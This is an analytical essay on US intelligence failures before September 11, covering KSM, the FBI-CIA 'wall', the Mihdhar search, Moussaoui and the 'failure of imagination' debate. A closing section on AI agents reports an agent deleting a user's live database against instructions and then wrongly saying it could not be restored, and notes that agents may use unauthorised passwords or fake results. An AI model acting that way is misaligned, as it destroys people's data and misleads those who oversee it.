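In September 2000, the Bin Laden unit correctly suspected that al-Ballushi was KSM. It asked for more information, got no answer and dropped the matter.

The June report reached many more people, including the chief of the Bin Laden unit, several analysts and the officer in the Renditions Branch. CIA headquarters presumed that Khaled was KSM, and in July the source picked out KSM's photograph. The Renditions Branch replied that it doubted the real KSM would come to the United States, and reminded the field that it had the main responsibility for him. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that anyone reacted to the August cable before the attacks.

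Someone who had all four reports could have concluded that the man who once planned to blow up a dozen airliners was now a senior figure in al Qaeda and was sending people to the United States. The reports gave no date, target or method, but KSM's file might have suggested a method, since the Manila plot alone was reason enough to think about airliners. The inspectors' list of what the CIA had heard about him before September 11 also includes purported plans to train Arab pilots in the United States and to fly a plane full of explosives into the agency's headquarters. The list gives no source or date for these plans, so the item about pilots needs the same caution as the later versions of Murad's confession.

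There was also very little time left after 28 August. Investigators later found that KSM had been in contact with a telephone used by Ramzi Binalshibh, who helped coordinate the plot from Germany. The 9/11 Commission thought that following this trail would have required substantial help from the German government.

Officers from the Center who read a draft of the internal report said it relied on hindsight. They said they had been pursuing hundreds of known terrorists and thousands of possible ones, that KSM used many aliases, and that much of the reporting was poor and some of it invented. The point about aliases is weak, because the Bin Laden unit had worked out who was behind them. The quality of the reporting is a better defence. The June source also claimed that KSM often travelled to the United States himself, which must have made the rest of the source's account harder to believe.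 But KSM was already one of the Center's main targets, so nobody had to pick him out from thousands of names. When the inspectors asked Center officers in 2003 why they had missed his role, two key people said they had still seen no evidence from before the attacks that he belonged to al Qaeda, while three others insisted that the Center had known.

The Center's analysts could have settled the question, but no branch of their group was responsible for KSM. One explanation was that they had never thought he was a member of al Qaeda, but this was circular because someone would have had to study him to find out. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no mention of him in any finished intelligence report the group produced between 1998 and the attacks. Even an October 2000 assessment of Islamic terrorist networks in Southeast Asia, where he had planned the Manila plot, did not mention him.

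The Center's managers disagreed about who was supposed to be watching him. The chief said it was the group that included the Bin Laden unit. His deputy said the unit and the Renditions Branch would have worked on him together. The unit's officers believed he was the Renditions Branch's responsibility.

### Cases and statistics at the FBI

Because the FBI rewarded arrests and convictions, counterterrorism did little for an agent's career, and most agents who reached management had little experience of it. The Phoenix agent who warned headquarters about flight schools said that counterterrorism had always been a "bastard stepchild" of the Bureau because it did not generate the statistics that drug and violent crime cases did (quoted in Hill 2002, *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication*).

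The FBI assigned each investigation to a single field office, known as the office of origin. This prevented duplicated work, and the New York office developed real expertise on Bin Laden because it had all the cases involving him. But agents elsewhere had no control over those cases and received no credit for helping, so they were often reluctant to spend much time on them.

Headquarters had trouble overcoming this reluctance. In 1999 it asked 24 field offices to look into a report that a terrorist group other than al Qaeda planned to send students to the United States for aviation training. As far as Hill's staff could find, the offices did little or nothing. Some raised legal questions about the privacy of student records. The former head of the headquarters unit that sent the request dismissed these as excuses. He compared such work to drilling for oil, where most wells are dry but one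 success justifies the effort. An office that headquarters judged by its convictions had little reason to take on work that would usually find nothing.

FBI analysts mostly supported existing cases, and their access to the files they needed depended heavily on whom they knew in the squads that held them. Headquarters had one analytic unit for counterterrorism and five operational units. Two of the operational units either tried to recruit any competent new analyst or refused to share information with them. Five analysts had moved to operational units this way. Hill concluded that nobody was left in a strategic analysis role, although the analytic unit still had one analyst assigned to al Qaeda. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism, told the 9/11 Commission he wished he had had 500 analysts looking at information about threats from Bin Laden "instead of two".

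The FBI's 1998 five-year plan called for a professional corps of analysts, and a new division was supposed to identify trends in terrorism and work out what the Bureau did not know. Senior operational managers resisted the division, and it never received enough people or money. The 9/11 Commission found that by September 2001 the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States.

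Without an analysis of patterns across cases, officials had little to go on except the number of cases. In August 2001 the CIA told President Bush that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to Bin Laden. Bush later recalled finding this heartening. But the CIA was repeating what the FBI had told it, and the figure did not show what the suspects might be planning together.

### How the wall grew

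Grand jury secrecy limited what prosecutors could give to the intelligence agencies. The wall, which was partly rules and partly exaggerated beliefs about them, kept intelligence officers from sharing information with criminal investigators.

The rules went back to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. To get a warrant, the FBI had to show that the target was probably working for a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. Judges read the act as allowing these warrants only when the primary purpose was to gather foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use them to avoid the requirements of an ordinary criminal warrant. The Justice Department concluded that FBI agents could tell prosecutors what they had found, but prosecutors could not direct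 the surveillance.

For years the two sides managed this informally. In 1994, prosecutors charged Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often during the investigation that officials worried a judge might find they had misused the act, and that Ames might escape conviction. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures that regulated how agents passed intelligence to prosecutors but still required agents to pass it on.

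Officials misread the procedures almost at once. The Justice Department office that took the FBI's applications to the special court made itself the only channel for passing information to prosecutors, although Reno had not given it that role. It threatened to stop presenting applications if it could not control what prosecutors received. Reno's procedures covered only dealings between agents and prosecutors, but pressure from this office, the court and the FBI's own leaders created barriers between intelligence agents and criminal agents, even on the same squad. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could be a career stopper. Agents came to believe that they could not share anything from this kind of surveillance with criminal investigators, and eventually that they could not share any intelligence with them, even if it came from the CIA or the NSA and had nothing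 to do with the act.

Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general who oversaw the drafting of the 1995 procedures, later sat on the 9/11 Commission. That is a reason to be careful with the commission's conclusion that the main fault lay in how people applied them. But the conclusion was supported by three reviews, from 1999, 2000 and 2001, which each found that officials routinely ignored the procedures' purpose.

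### The search for Mihdhar

In August 2001 this confusion kept experienced investigators out of the search for two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The two men had flown to Los Angeles in January 2000, days after CIA officers had tracked them to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that from January to March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the travels of the two men and their associates. Officers at the Center knew by January that Mihdhar had an American visa and by March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist. One CIA officer reported that the FBI had received Mihdhar's travel documents, but the inspectors could not establish whether it had and found no sign that anyone had checked.

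Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000. On 11 June 2001, analysts from the CIA and the FBI met the FBI agents in New York investigating the attack on the USS *Cole* and showed them surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why someone had been following the people in them. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles but did not mention them, and later said that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

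The FBI analyst, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Jane", had NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so she too did not tell the agents about them. The agents would have recognised the facility from their own work on the embassy bombings. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

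The search for Mihdhar began almost by chance. A CIA officer on loan to the FBI asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to reread the old cables in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and saw at once why it mattered. The next day immigration officials confirmed that Mihdhar had entered the country again in July. By 24 August both men were on the watchlist.

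Jane sent the New York office a request to find Mihdhar on 28 August, the same day that the cable identifying KSM as Mukhtar reached the CIA's Bin Laden unit. She had asked an agent there to start as soon as possible, but she marked the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. A supervisor in New York forwarded it to several agents, including one who had spent a long time in Malaysia looking for KSM, but nobody knew that Mihdhar was working for KSM.

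One of the *Cole* investigators asked to join the search. Jane told him that the wall prevented it because he worked on criminal cases, and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He insisted that she consult the FBI's national security lawyers, and she did. She then told him that only intelligence agents could look for Mihdhar, or even be in the room if the FBI interviewed him. The investigator replied that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

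The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The FBI wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the *Cole* attack, so the agent could have looked for him under the open criminal case. The NSA had approved sharing its information with that agent. Instead, the FBI assigned the search to a single intelligence agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local criminal and driving licence records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he sent a request for help to Los Angeles.

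Mihdhar and Hazmi had used their real names in the United States, and the Commission believed that a larger and better search might have found them, with some luck. The authorities could then have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. The Commission rejected the claim of some FBI agents that they could only have followed the men onto the planes. The effect of the arrests is harder to judge. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had already adapted when other members failed to enter the country. But the hijackers might have abandoned the plan if they had learned of the arrests.

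The wall explains only part of what went wrong. No rule required Jane to mark the request as routine or the New York office to give it to one inexperienced agent. The CIA's failure to add the two men to the watchlist in 2000 had nothing to do with the wall.

### The estimate that was right

In July 1995, the same month as Reno's procedures, the intelligence agencies described the danger well in the National Intelligence Estimate that mentioned the idea of crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. They recognised that the 1993 bombers had meant to kill a large number of people rather than achieve a traditional political goal. They predicted more attacks inside the United States and expected the danger to grow over the next several years. They listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation as possible targets.

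The 1995 National Intelligence Estimate described the greatest threat as "transient groupings of individuals" who had no strong organisation but could use training camps and safe havens around the world. This fitted Yousef and KSM very well, and the 9/11 Commission called it an excellent summary of what was then known. The estimate also predicted that people like the 1993 bombers would try again.

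The description was soon out of date, as Jamal al Fadl and other informants identified Bin Laden as the head of his own organisation. The 1997 update left out this finding. It said that the danger described in 1995 would persist, but mentioned Bin Laden in only three sentences over six pages. Its key points called him a "terrorist financier", and the update did not mention al Qaeda. The agencies completed no further estimate on terrorism before September 11.

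John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, told the Commission that the Counterterrorist Center's output as a whole had "dramatically eclipsed" anything a new estimate could have contained. The Center produced good papers, including studies of Bin Laden's political philosophy, his command of a global network and how al Qaeda operated. But McLaughlin conceded that most of its 30 to 40 analysts' work dealt with collecting intelligence. No paper gave a complete account of Bin Laden's strategy or of how many earlier attacks his organisation had been involved in.

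The Commission thought that a new estimate could have forced senior officials to argue about how serious the threat was. In a note of 4 September 2001, Clarke described two views of al Qaeda, and nobody had made the government choose between them. One implicitly treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, and the other saw it as the spearhead of a much larger movement. Existing policy might have been enough if the first view was right.

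The response to the 1995 estimate is a reason to doubt that another one would have changed much. The estimate correctly identified the attackers' intentions and many of the likely targets, but it did not make anyone responsible for watching for such attacks. In the following years the FAA still concentrated on bombs, the FBI completed no assessment of the domestic threat, and the CIA moved KSM's file to a branch without analysts.

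The agencies could work together when they were alarmed enough. In December 1999, after arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border exposed plots timed for the millennium, the FBI shared information it normally withheld. Some intelligence even reached local police and airport managers. After the holiday, the agencies went back to keeping information to themselves.

As early as 1994, a CIA inspector general had criticised the Center's ability to warn of attacks. In late 2000 CIA director George Tenet recognised that the agency did too little strategic analysis of al Qaeda, and in July 2001 the Center set up a branch for this work. It received permission to add about ten analysts but struggled to find them. The head of the branch started work on 10 September 2001.

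## The finding of a failure of imagination and its critics

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission concluded that the September 11 attacks had revealed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination became the most famous. The Commission found that quite a few officials had thought of terrorists using aircraft as weapons, some more than once, but no agency had assigned anyone to work on the problem. Many people nonetheless take "failure of imagination" to mean that nobody in the government had thought of it.

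### Earlier scenarios

American officials had known since 1995 about Murad's idea of crashing a plane into the CIA's headquarters. The Commission's chapter on hindsight listed other occasions when somebody in the government had considered the possibility of a similar attack.

| When | Who considered it | Scenario | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Richard Clarke, for the Atlanta Olympics | An attack on the Games from the air | The Defense Department declined to contribute, so Clarke tried to assemble an air defence from Treasury Department resources |
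| 1998 | Clarke, with the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service | Terrorists seize a small jet in Atlanta, load it with explosives and head for Washington | The Pentagon could launch aircraft but had no procedure for getting the president's orders on using force; the exercise ended without a clear answer |
| August 1998 | The intelligence agencies | Libyans crash a plane into the World Trade Center | Nobody could corroborate the report |
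| September 1998 | The intelligence agencies | Somebody flies a plane full of explosives into an American city | Nobody could corroborate the report |
| August 1999 | The FAA's intelligence unit | A suicide hijacking by Bin Laden's followers | The analysts judged it unlikely |
| Before September 2001 | NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace | A hijacked airliner from overseas hits the Pentagon | Planners dropped the idea from an exercise as unrealistic and a distraction from its main subject, a war in Korea |

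Clarke told the Commission that his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's thrillers than from warnings by the intelligence agencies. He put much of his effort into protecting particular events. He worried about aircraft again before the G8 summit in Genoa in July 2001, when the Italian government closed the airspace and put anti-aircraft batteries at the airport. Officials can defend an Olympics or a summit for a week or two because it has a set date and place, but nobody provided the same protection on ordinary days.

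The FAA's analysts came closest to anticipating the actual plot, but they dismissed the idea for a reason that made sense at the time. They assumed that Bin Laden's followers would hijack a plane to negotiate the release of prisoners, above all Omar Abdel Rahman, which they could not do if they died in the attack. A briefing for President Clinton the previous December had described such a plan. By putting Abdel Rahman in prison, prosecutors had given al Qaeda a plausible motive for a conventional hijacking, which made a suicide hijacking seem less likely. The CIA's analysts might have questioned whether al Qaeda wanted to bargain, but they never wrote an assessment of how it might use a hijacked plane.

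### Four steps against a surprise attack

The Commission did not propose hiring more imaginative people. It wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" imagination, and it thought the government already had one. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the intelligence agencies spent decades working out how to detect a surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. Practitioners described their methods to the Commission in different ways, but nearly all the methods had four steps in common:

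1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Choose indicators for the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where possible.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous attacks, or at least arrange for an earlier warning.

An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that somebody is preparing a particular kind of attack. It must be chosen in advance because an official who reads about an odd flight student has little reason to report it unless somebody has already decided that such students matter.

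The agencies applied these methods to al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the Commission found no sign that they regularly applied them to anything else al Qaeda might do. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which by then was responsible for warning about terrorist attacks, did not work out how terrorists might use a hijacked plane, either from its own perspective or from theirs. The Commission believed that such an exercise would soon have shown the attackers' main difficulty, finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. By KSM's account, he had faced much the same difficulty when he took his plan to Bin Laden in 1996.

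Attackers who lacked pilots would have to train some, so the Center could have asked for reports of suspected extremists learning to fly large jets or trying to buy advanced flight simulators. It chose no indicators for this kind of attack and did not request such reports, though two arrived in the summer of 2001.

The first came from an FBI agent in Phoenix. The 9/11 Commission recounts that he wrote to headquarters and to two colleagues in New York in July. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending civil aviation schools in Arizona, and he suspected a coordinated effort by Bin Laden to send students to such schools. He recommended that headquarters list the schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies, and seek authority to obtain visa information about applicants. Headquarters did none of this. The managers he had written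 to did not see the memo until after the attacks, and according to Hill the FAA first received it in 2002, from the congressional inquiry's staff.

The Phoenix memo's author was mainly worried about a bomb on an aircraft, as on Pan Am Flight 103, although people often describe the memo as a prediction of September 11. He suspected students of aeronautical engineering as well as pilots. The Commission did not believe that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought the memo might have led the FBI to take the next case more seriously.

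Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying, arrived at a Minnesota flight school in August and said he wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 for his ego. The FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation on 15 August. Its agent learned that Moussaoui held jihadist beliefs and had $32,000 in the bank that he could not plausibly explain. Moussaoui became agitated when the agent asked about his religion or whether he had visited any of Pakistan's neighbours. The agent concluded that he was preparing an attack connected with his flying lessons, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa.

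FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search Zacarias Moussaoui's laptop, but officials at headquarters did not think there was enough evidence for a criminal warrant. An intelligence warrant required a link to a foreign power, and the French government could connect him only with a rebel leader in Chechnya, a link the FBI's lawyers considered insufficient. An agent at headquarters complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor agreed and said he wanted to stop somebody from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, but the headquarters agent answered that this would not happen.

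The FBI received two pieces of information too late, either of which could have settled the argument about Moussaoui. Ahmed Ressam, who had planned to bomb Los Angeles airport at the millennium and was by then cooperating with investigators, recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan camps. The FBI's London office raised Moussaoui's case with British officials on 3 September, as an aside after a meeting about a more urgent matter. The British government learned on 13 September that he had attended an al Qaeda camp.

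News of Moussaoui's arrest reached the top of the CIA but not the top of the FBI. On 23 August George Tenet received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He had spent the summer warning that a major attack was coming, but he saw no link between Moussaoui and al Qaeda, considered the case the FBI's business, and did not discuss it with anyone at the Bureau or the White House. A list of indicators would have been most useful here, because Tenet's staff could have used it to recognise what the headline meant without relying on anyone's insight.

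Nobody took the fourth step either. The FAA reacted to specific, credible threats but did not look for general weaknesses, and no other agency did so for targets inside the United States. The Commission thought that if officials had seriously examined suicide hijacking, they could have lengthened the no-fly list, searched the passengers selected by the airlines' computer system, put armed marshals on domestic flights, hardened cockpit doors, or taught crews to expect a different kind of hijacker.

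The Commission wrote that the old methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". That seems fair, but they might not have worked even if tried. Analysts had developed them mainly to watch the Soviet Union, whose armed forces could hardly have prepared an attack without conspicuous activity. Nineteen men, a few of whom had taken flying lessons, are much harder to detect. When the FBI told the FAA about Moussaoui, the FAA commented that people from the Middle East often attended American flight schools, so attendance alone would have been a nearly useless indicator. The methods might have worked if somebody had chosen a narrower indicator, such as a suspected extremist with no proper training paying cash to practise on a 747 simulator, which is much rarer.

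### Hundreds or thousands

The Commission also thought that officials had misjudged the scale of the threat. In his note of 4 September 2001, Clarke asked Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, to imagine the day after an attack, with hundreds of Americans dead. The Commission pointed out that he did not write thousands.

Clarke was among the most alarmed officials in Washington, so most others presumably imagined less. Before September 11, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The government had put far more effort into containing Serbia in the late 1990s than into fighting al Qaeda. As far as the Commission could tell, no polling organisation in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 thought the public cared enough about terrorism to ask about it in a major national survey. A few months before the attacks, a former head of analysis at the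 Counterterrorist Center wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic", "grand" or "super" terrorism because, as he correctly noted, most terrorism was not like that.

Yousef's two failed plots could have corrected this. They killed seven people, but he had hoped to kill 250,000 in New York, and the Manila air plot threatened about 4,000. Officials who judged the danger by the deaths so far would have reached a figure like Clarke's or lower, while those who judged it by what the plotters were trying to do would have reached a much higher one. The Manila figure was more credible than the New York one because it was based on how many people could have been aboard twelve airliners that the plotters had chosen and begun making bombs for.

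### Four other explanations

The political scientist Zegart (2007) argues in *Spying Blind* that the country was vulnerable mainly because its intelligence agencies had failed to adapt to the end of the Cold War, which she sees as a deeper problem than any lapse of foresight. She says their staff resisted new tasks and technology, the agencies promoted people for the wrong things, and their structure kept them from working as a whole. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies, including the FBI. By her count, the government successfully carried out 35 of them, about a tenth, and took no action on 268.

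These numbers are good evidence of inertia but weaker evidence about September 11, because she would also have to show that some of the neglected recommendations could have affected the plot. Some of her other figures are disputable. She counts five analysts assigned to Bin Laden at the Counterterrorist Center, but the CIA told Hill's staff in 2002 that the equivalent of about 49 had worked on him across the agency. In her best example, though a small one, she argues that the CIA took twenty months to put Khalid al Mihdhar on the watchlist because it had no formal training in listing al Qaeda members and no settled habit of doing so. One employee told congressional investigators that the task was "not incumbent" even on the Bin Laden unit.

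Paul Pillar, deputy chief of the Center in the 1990s, explains the same lapse differently. In *Unintelligent Design*, a long attack in The National Interest on the Commission's reforms, he wrote that procedures for watchlisting already existed, but officers either used them carelessly or had so much to read that a moment's inattention was enough to miss something. That could explain an oversight by one officer, or three, but it is a poor explanation of why nobody acted when 50 to 60 people had read cables about the future hijackers' travels. Zegart's argument is more convincing on this point.

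Pillar (2021), in *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer*, also defends the analysts' record. He calls their work a strategic success because the annual threat assessment in early 2001 had named terrorism, and Bin Laden's group in particular, as the greatest threat to American security. He considers the failure tactical, since nobody found out enough about the plot to stop it. He objects to the phrase "failure of imagination" because people had already imagined using airliners as weapons and had tried it. He thinks the difficulty is working out which of many imagined methods a terrorist will use, and where.

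Part of this criticism is wrong, because the Commission itself had listed the earlier scenarios. Pillar's point about choosing between them is much harder to answer. The Commission's four steps begin with the "most dangerous" possibilities, and in 2001 it was far from obvious which those were. In March of that year even Clarke, who had worried about aircraft for five years, warned Rice about a truck bomb outside the White House and called it the terrorists' "weapon of choice".

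Pillar has a stake in the argument, because he was the former head of analysis who had warned against concentrating on "super" terrorism. His claim of strategic success also depends on what the analysts' warning was supposed to achieve. The analysts had told policymakers who the enemy was, but the Commission thought neither president fully understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon.

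Erik Dahl goes further and argues that more imagination would not have helped. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), he writes that most intelligence studies examine only attacks that succeeded. Investigators nearly always find that somebody had a warning, but they cannot learn what makes a warning effective without also studying plots that failed. Dahl found that officials had stopped several such plots with precise information about what the plotters were doing, mostly from informants, surveillance and tips from the public. In 2007 the FBI broke up a plan to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, after a shop assistant reported a video that some of the men had brought in for copying. Dahl compared a wider range of intelligence failures and successes in his later book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, and again concluded that prevention takes precise tactical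 intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it.

One of Dahl's cases is the plot against New York landmarks that the FBI broke up in June 1993. The agencies that stopped it had missed the Trade Center bombing four months earlier, so reorganisation cannot explain the difference. Dahl credits the bombing, which sent investigators looking for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen. If he is right, the 1993 bombing helped to prevent the landmarks attack, though not the September 11 attacks.

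Dahl's comparison improves on studying disasters alone, but most of his foiled plots were the work of people inside the United States whom an informant could join. He concedes that none of the recent plots involved al Qaeda's "first team". The Moussaoui case also doesn't fit his theory well. The FBI's Minneapolis office had a suspect in custody, knew about his training and suspected a hijacking, which is about as precise and local as intelligence gets, but headquarters was not receptive. Officials there might have been more receptive if somebody had already told them that suicide hijacking was a serious possibility, and that is what the Commission meant by imagination.

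Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, was the most sceptical of the four that such attacks could be prevented. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of his books in the Alberta Law Review, sets out his reasons. Agencies never have enough information, what they have is scattered, and the same facts usually support several interpretations. People readily believe that something will happen again, but they find it hard to adopt a working theory that something unprecedented will happen. After the event, the right interpretation looks obvious, although it may not have been practically available beforehand.

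Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, quotes Posner's paradox that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker is weak and the plan seems unlikely to work. He argues that the victim discounts the danger, and that weak enemies have far more long shots available than strong enemies have good plans, and nobody can guard against every long shot. September 11 fits this argument well, but Yousef's circle had made it easier to tell which long shots to guard against. In 1993 they wrote in a draft letter on an office computer that they would keep attacking the World Trade Center, and by 1995 they had turned to airliners.

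In *Remaking Domestic Intelligence* (2005), Posner called the FBI's performance before the attacks the most lacklustre of any agency, citing Moussaoui and the Phoenix memo, and proposed a separate domestic intelligence service on the Canadian model. This criticism is hard to fully reconcile with his view that the attacks were nearly inevitable, because if better work on Moussaoui would have mattered, they were less inevitable than he suggested.

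### Could the plot have been stopped?

The former White House official Richard Falkenrath complained in *International Security* in the winter of 2004–05 that the 9/11 Commission had never explained how different policies could have prevented the attacks. Hill in 2002 and Zegart five years later both wrote that no one will ever know whether prevention was possible. Still, some versions of the claim are more believable than others. To argue that officials could have prevented September 11 by learning from the failed plots, one has to accept four premises:

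1. The evidence showed persistent intent.
2. Somebody could have put the evidence together.
3. The result would have changed policy.
4. The new policy would have stopped this plot.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so the whole argument is weaker than any single premise. As an illustration, if each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be about 24 percent.

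The first premise is the best supported. By 1995 Yousef had gone from New York to Manila to a plan to attack cargo planes, and that year's intelligence estimate predicted more attacks. The briefing that President Bush received on 6 August 2001 contained similar evidence about Bin Laden, who had hinted in television interviews that his followers would follow Yousef's example. It also described how the authorities had arrested and deported some members of the Nairobi cell in 1997, a year before al Qaeda bombed the embassy there. The CIA's analysts concluded that Bin Laden "is not deterred by setbacks". Bush later described the briefing as historical in nature, despite its evidence of Bin Laden's persistence.

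The evidence did not clearly show a continuing interest in the Trade Center. That interest depended mostly on Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whose importance the CIA had not recognised.

Hindsight distorts the second premise the most. The Commission quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is always crystal clear after the event but beforehand is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Anyone who picks out the Phoenix memo, Moussaoui, Mihdhar and KSM's nickname today has already excluded thousands of reports that looked just as interesting at the time.

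Some evidence does not depend on hindsight. On 24 August 2001 the CIA sent a cable to London and Paris that described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker". The FBI supervisor in Minneapolis had the same thought and even named the World Trade Center, although he was trying to provoke headquarters and had no information about the target. So at least two offices reached the correct interpretation before the attacks from the facts of one case. The Phoenix memo had gone to the headquarters unit that was handling Moussaoui. Somebody could have put this information together, though perhaps only in the last three weeks before the attacks.

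The third premise is the weakest, at least for large changes in policy. Both presidents told the Commission they had understood that Bin Laden was dangerous, but officials in both administrations considered an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable. Neither president retaliated for the attack on the USS *Cole*. The Commission admitted that persuading NORAD to prepare for suicide hijackers before there had been any would have been a "tough sell".

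Even the alarm in the summer of 2001 changed little inside the United States, and a better analysis of the same danger would have gone to many of the same people. On 5 July Clarke's group briefed officials from the domestic agencies on the threat, and those present recalled being told not to pass it on to their field offices as a warning. Between May and September the FAA gave airlines 27 special security briefings. Two discussed hijackings overseas, but none discussed suicide hijackings.

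The exception was the millennium alert of December 1999, when the agencies mobilised. The Commission attributed this partly to the arrests in Jordan and the arrest of Ressam, which television news had covered heavily. Officials and the public had a real person to worry about. Moussaoui's case might have had the same effect if the FBI had announced his arrest and its suspicions. It could have done so at a press conference, without a new policy.

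On the fourth premise, Clarke admitted that his advice would not have prevented September 11 even if the new administration had acted on it at once. His admission is strong evidence because it counts against him. Much of his advice, such as an ultimatum to the Taliban backed by air strikes, targeted al Qaeda's refuge in Afghanistan, but the first hijackers had been living in the United States since January 2000.

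The defences on board the aircraft are a better candidate for a failure of imagination. On United Flight 93, the fourth plane, the passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the hijackers never reached their target. The passengers had no new equipment or training, but they no longer believed that the hijackers meant to land. If crews had known at take-off that the hijackers did not mean to land, they might have refused to open the cockpit doors, although the doors were weak.

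The Commission's what-ifs mostly involve routine police work and luck rather than changes in policy. It thought watchlisting alone would probably not have prevented the attacks. If the FBI had let Mihdhar and Hazmi into the country and patiently followed them, it might have learned much more, but it might also have lost them, and the Bureau in 2001 might not have been capable of such an operation. An FAA representative told the Joint Inquiry he believed his agency could have found both men in airline reservations if someone had given it their names. With quick help from the Germans, an all-out investigation of Moussaoui might have led to Ramzi Binalshibh and the core of the plot. Publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might also have derailed the plan.

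Each of these is uncertain, but none requires all four premises. An ordinary search for two named men, or a press release about one prisoner, could have worked even if nobody in Washington had a theory about Yousef and his uncle. This makes it somewhat more likely that better work would have stopped the attacks, and less likely that the main thing missing was a study of the 1993 bombing. Such a study would have helped mainly by giving people a reason to act faster.

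### The cost of following every warning

Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. On 24 May 2001 alone, officials were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and an anonymous caller's report of a cell in Canada. Between January and September the president's daily briefing included more than 40 articles related to Bin Laden.

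Suppose that 50 of 50,000 reports concern real plots, and that analysts flag 90 percent of the real ones and 2 percent of the rest. They will flag 45 real reports and 999 false ones, so an agent who follows up flagged reports will waste his time about 19 times in 20. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result as long as real plots are rare.

Every response to a warning also has drawbacks. In June 2001 the US Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. These precautions may have been worthwhile, since the accompanying arrests abroad perhaps averted attacks on two or three embassies. But Clarke had told Rice that a major attack was likely in July, and none came. Paul Wolfowitz questioned whether the reports were real, and whether Bin Laden might be testing American reactions.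 Posner's point about false alarms applies here, since they lull the people who hear them and discredit the person who gives them, even if he is right two months later. Moving staff to one threat also takes them from other work. Pillar recalls that when managers did this for counterterrorism after September 11, people began getting in each other's way while other subjects went uncovered.

All this is a strong argument against treating every report as the start of another September 11, but a much weaker one against following up failed attacks, because there were so few of them. Most of Clarke's tens of thousands of reports were claims that something might happen, whereas Yousef and his partners in New York and Manila had rented rooms, bought chemicals, built bombs and killed people. Most people caught in such attempts will never try again, and investigating all their friends would be wasteful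 and unjust. A sensible follow-up could have started with the known plotters who had got away. After the Manila trial in 1996 only a few were still free, including Abdul Rahman Yasin and KSM. The CIA was looking for both men, but only to have them arrested.

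## How botched actions by AI systems are handled and closed

Companies that build and run AI systems now also have failed attempts to follow up. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running programs, opening web pages or changing files, then checking the result and choosing the next step. A person sets the goal but does not approve every step, so an agent that cannot reach the goal in the intended way may delete something, use a password nobody gave it, or fake the result. A botched AI action is a harmful or forbidden step that an AI system takes towards some goal and that fails, gets caught or does little damage. Words such as "tried" describe what the agent did, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such words need not imply a human-like state of mind.

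When an AI system botches an action, someone has to notice it, stop it, repair the fault, decide whom to tell, and at some point go back to other work. The company that runs the agent usually makes all of these decisions itself.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. By his account, he had told it to change nothing without permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

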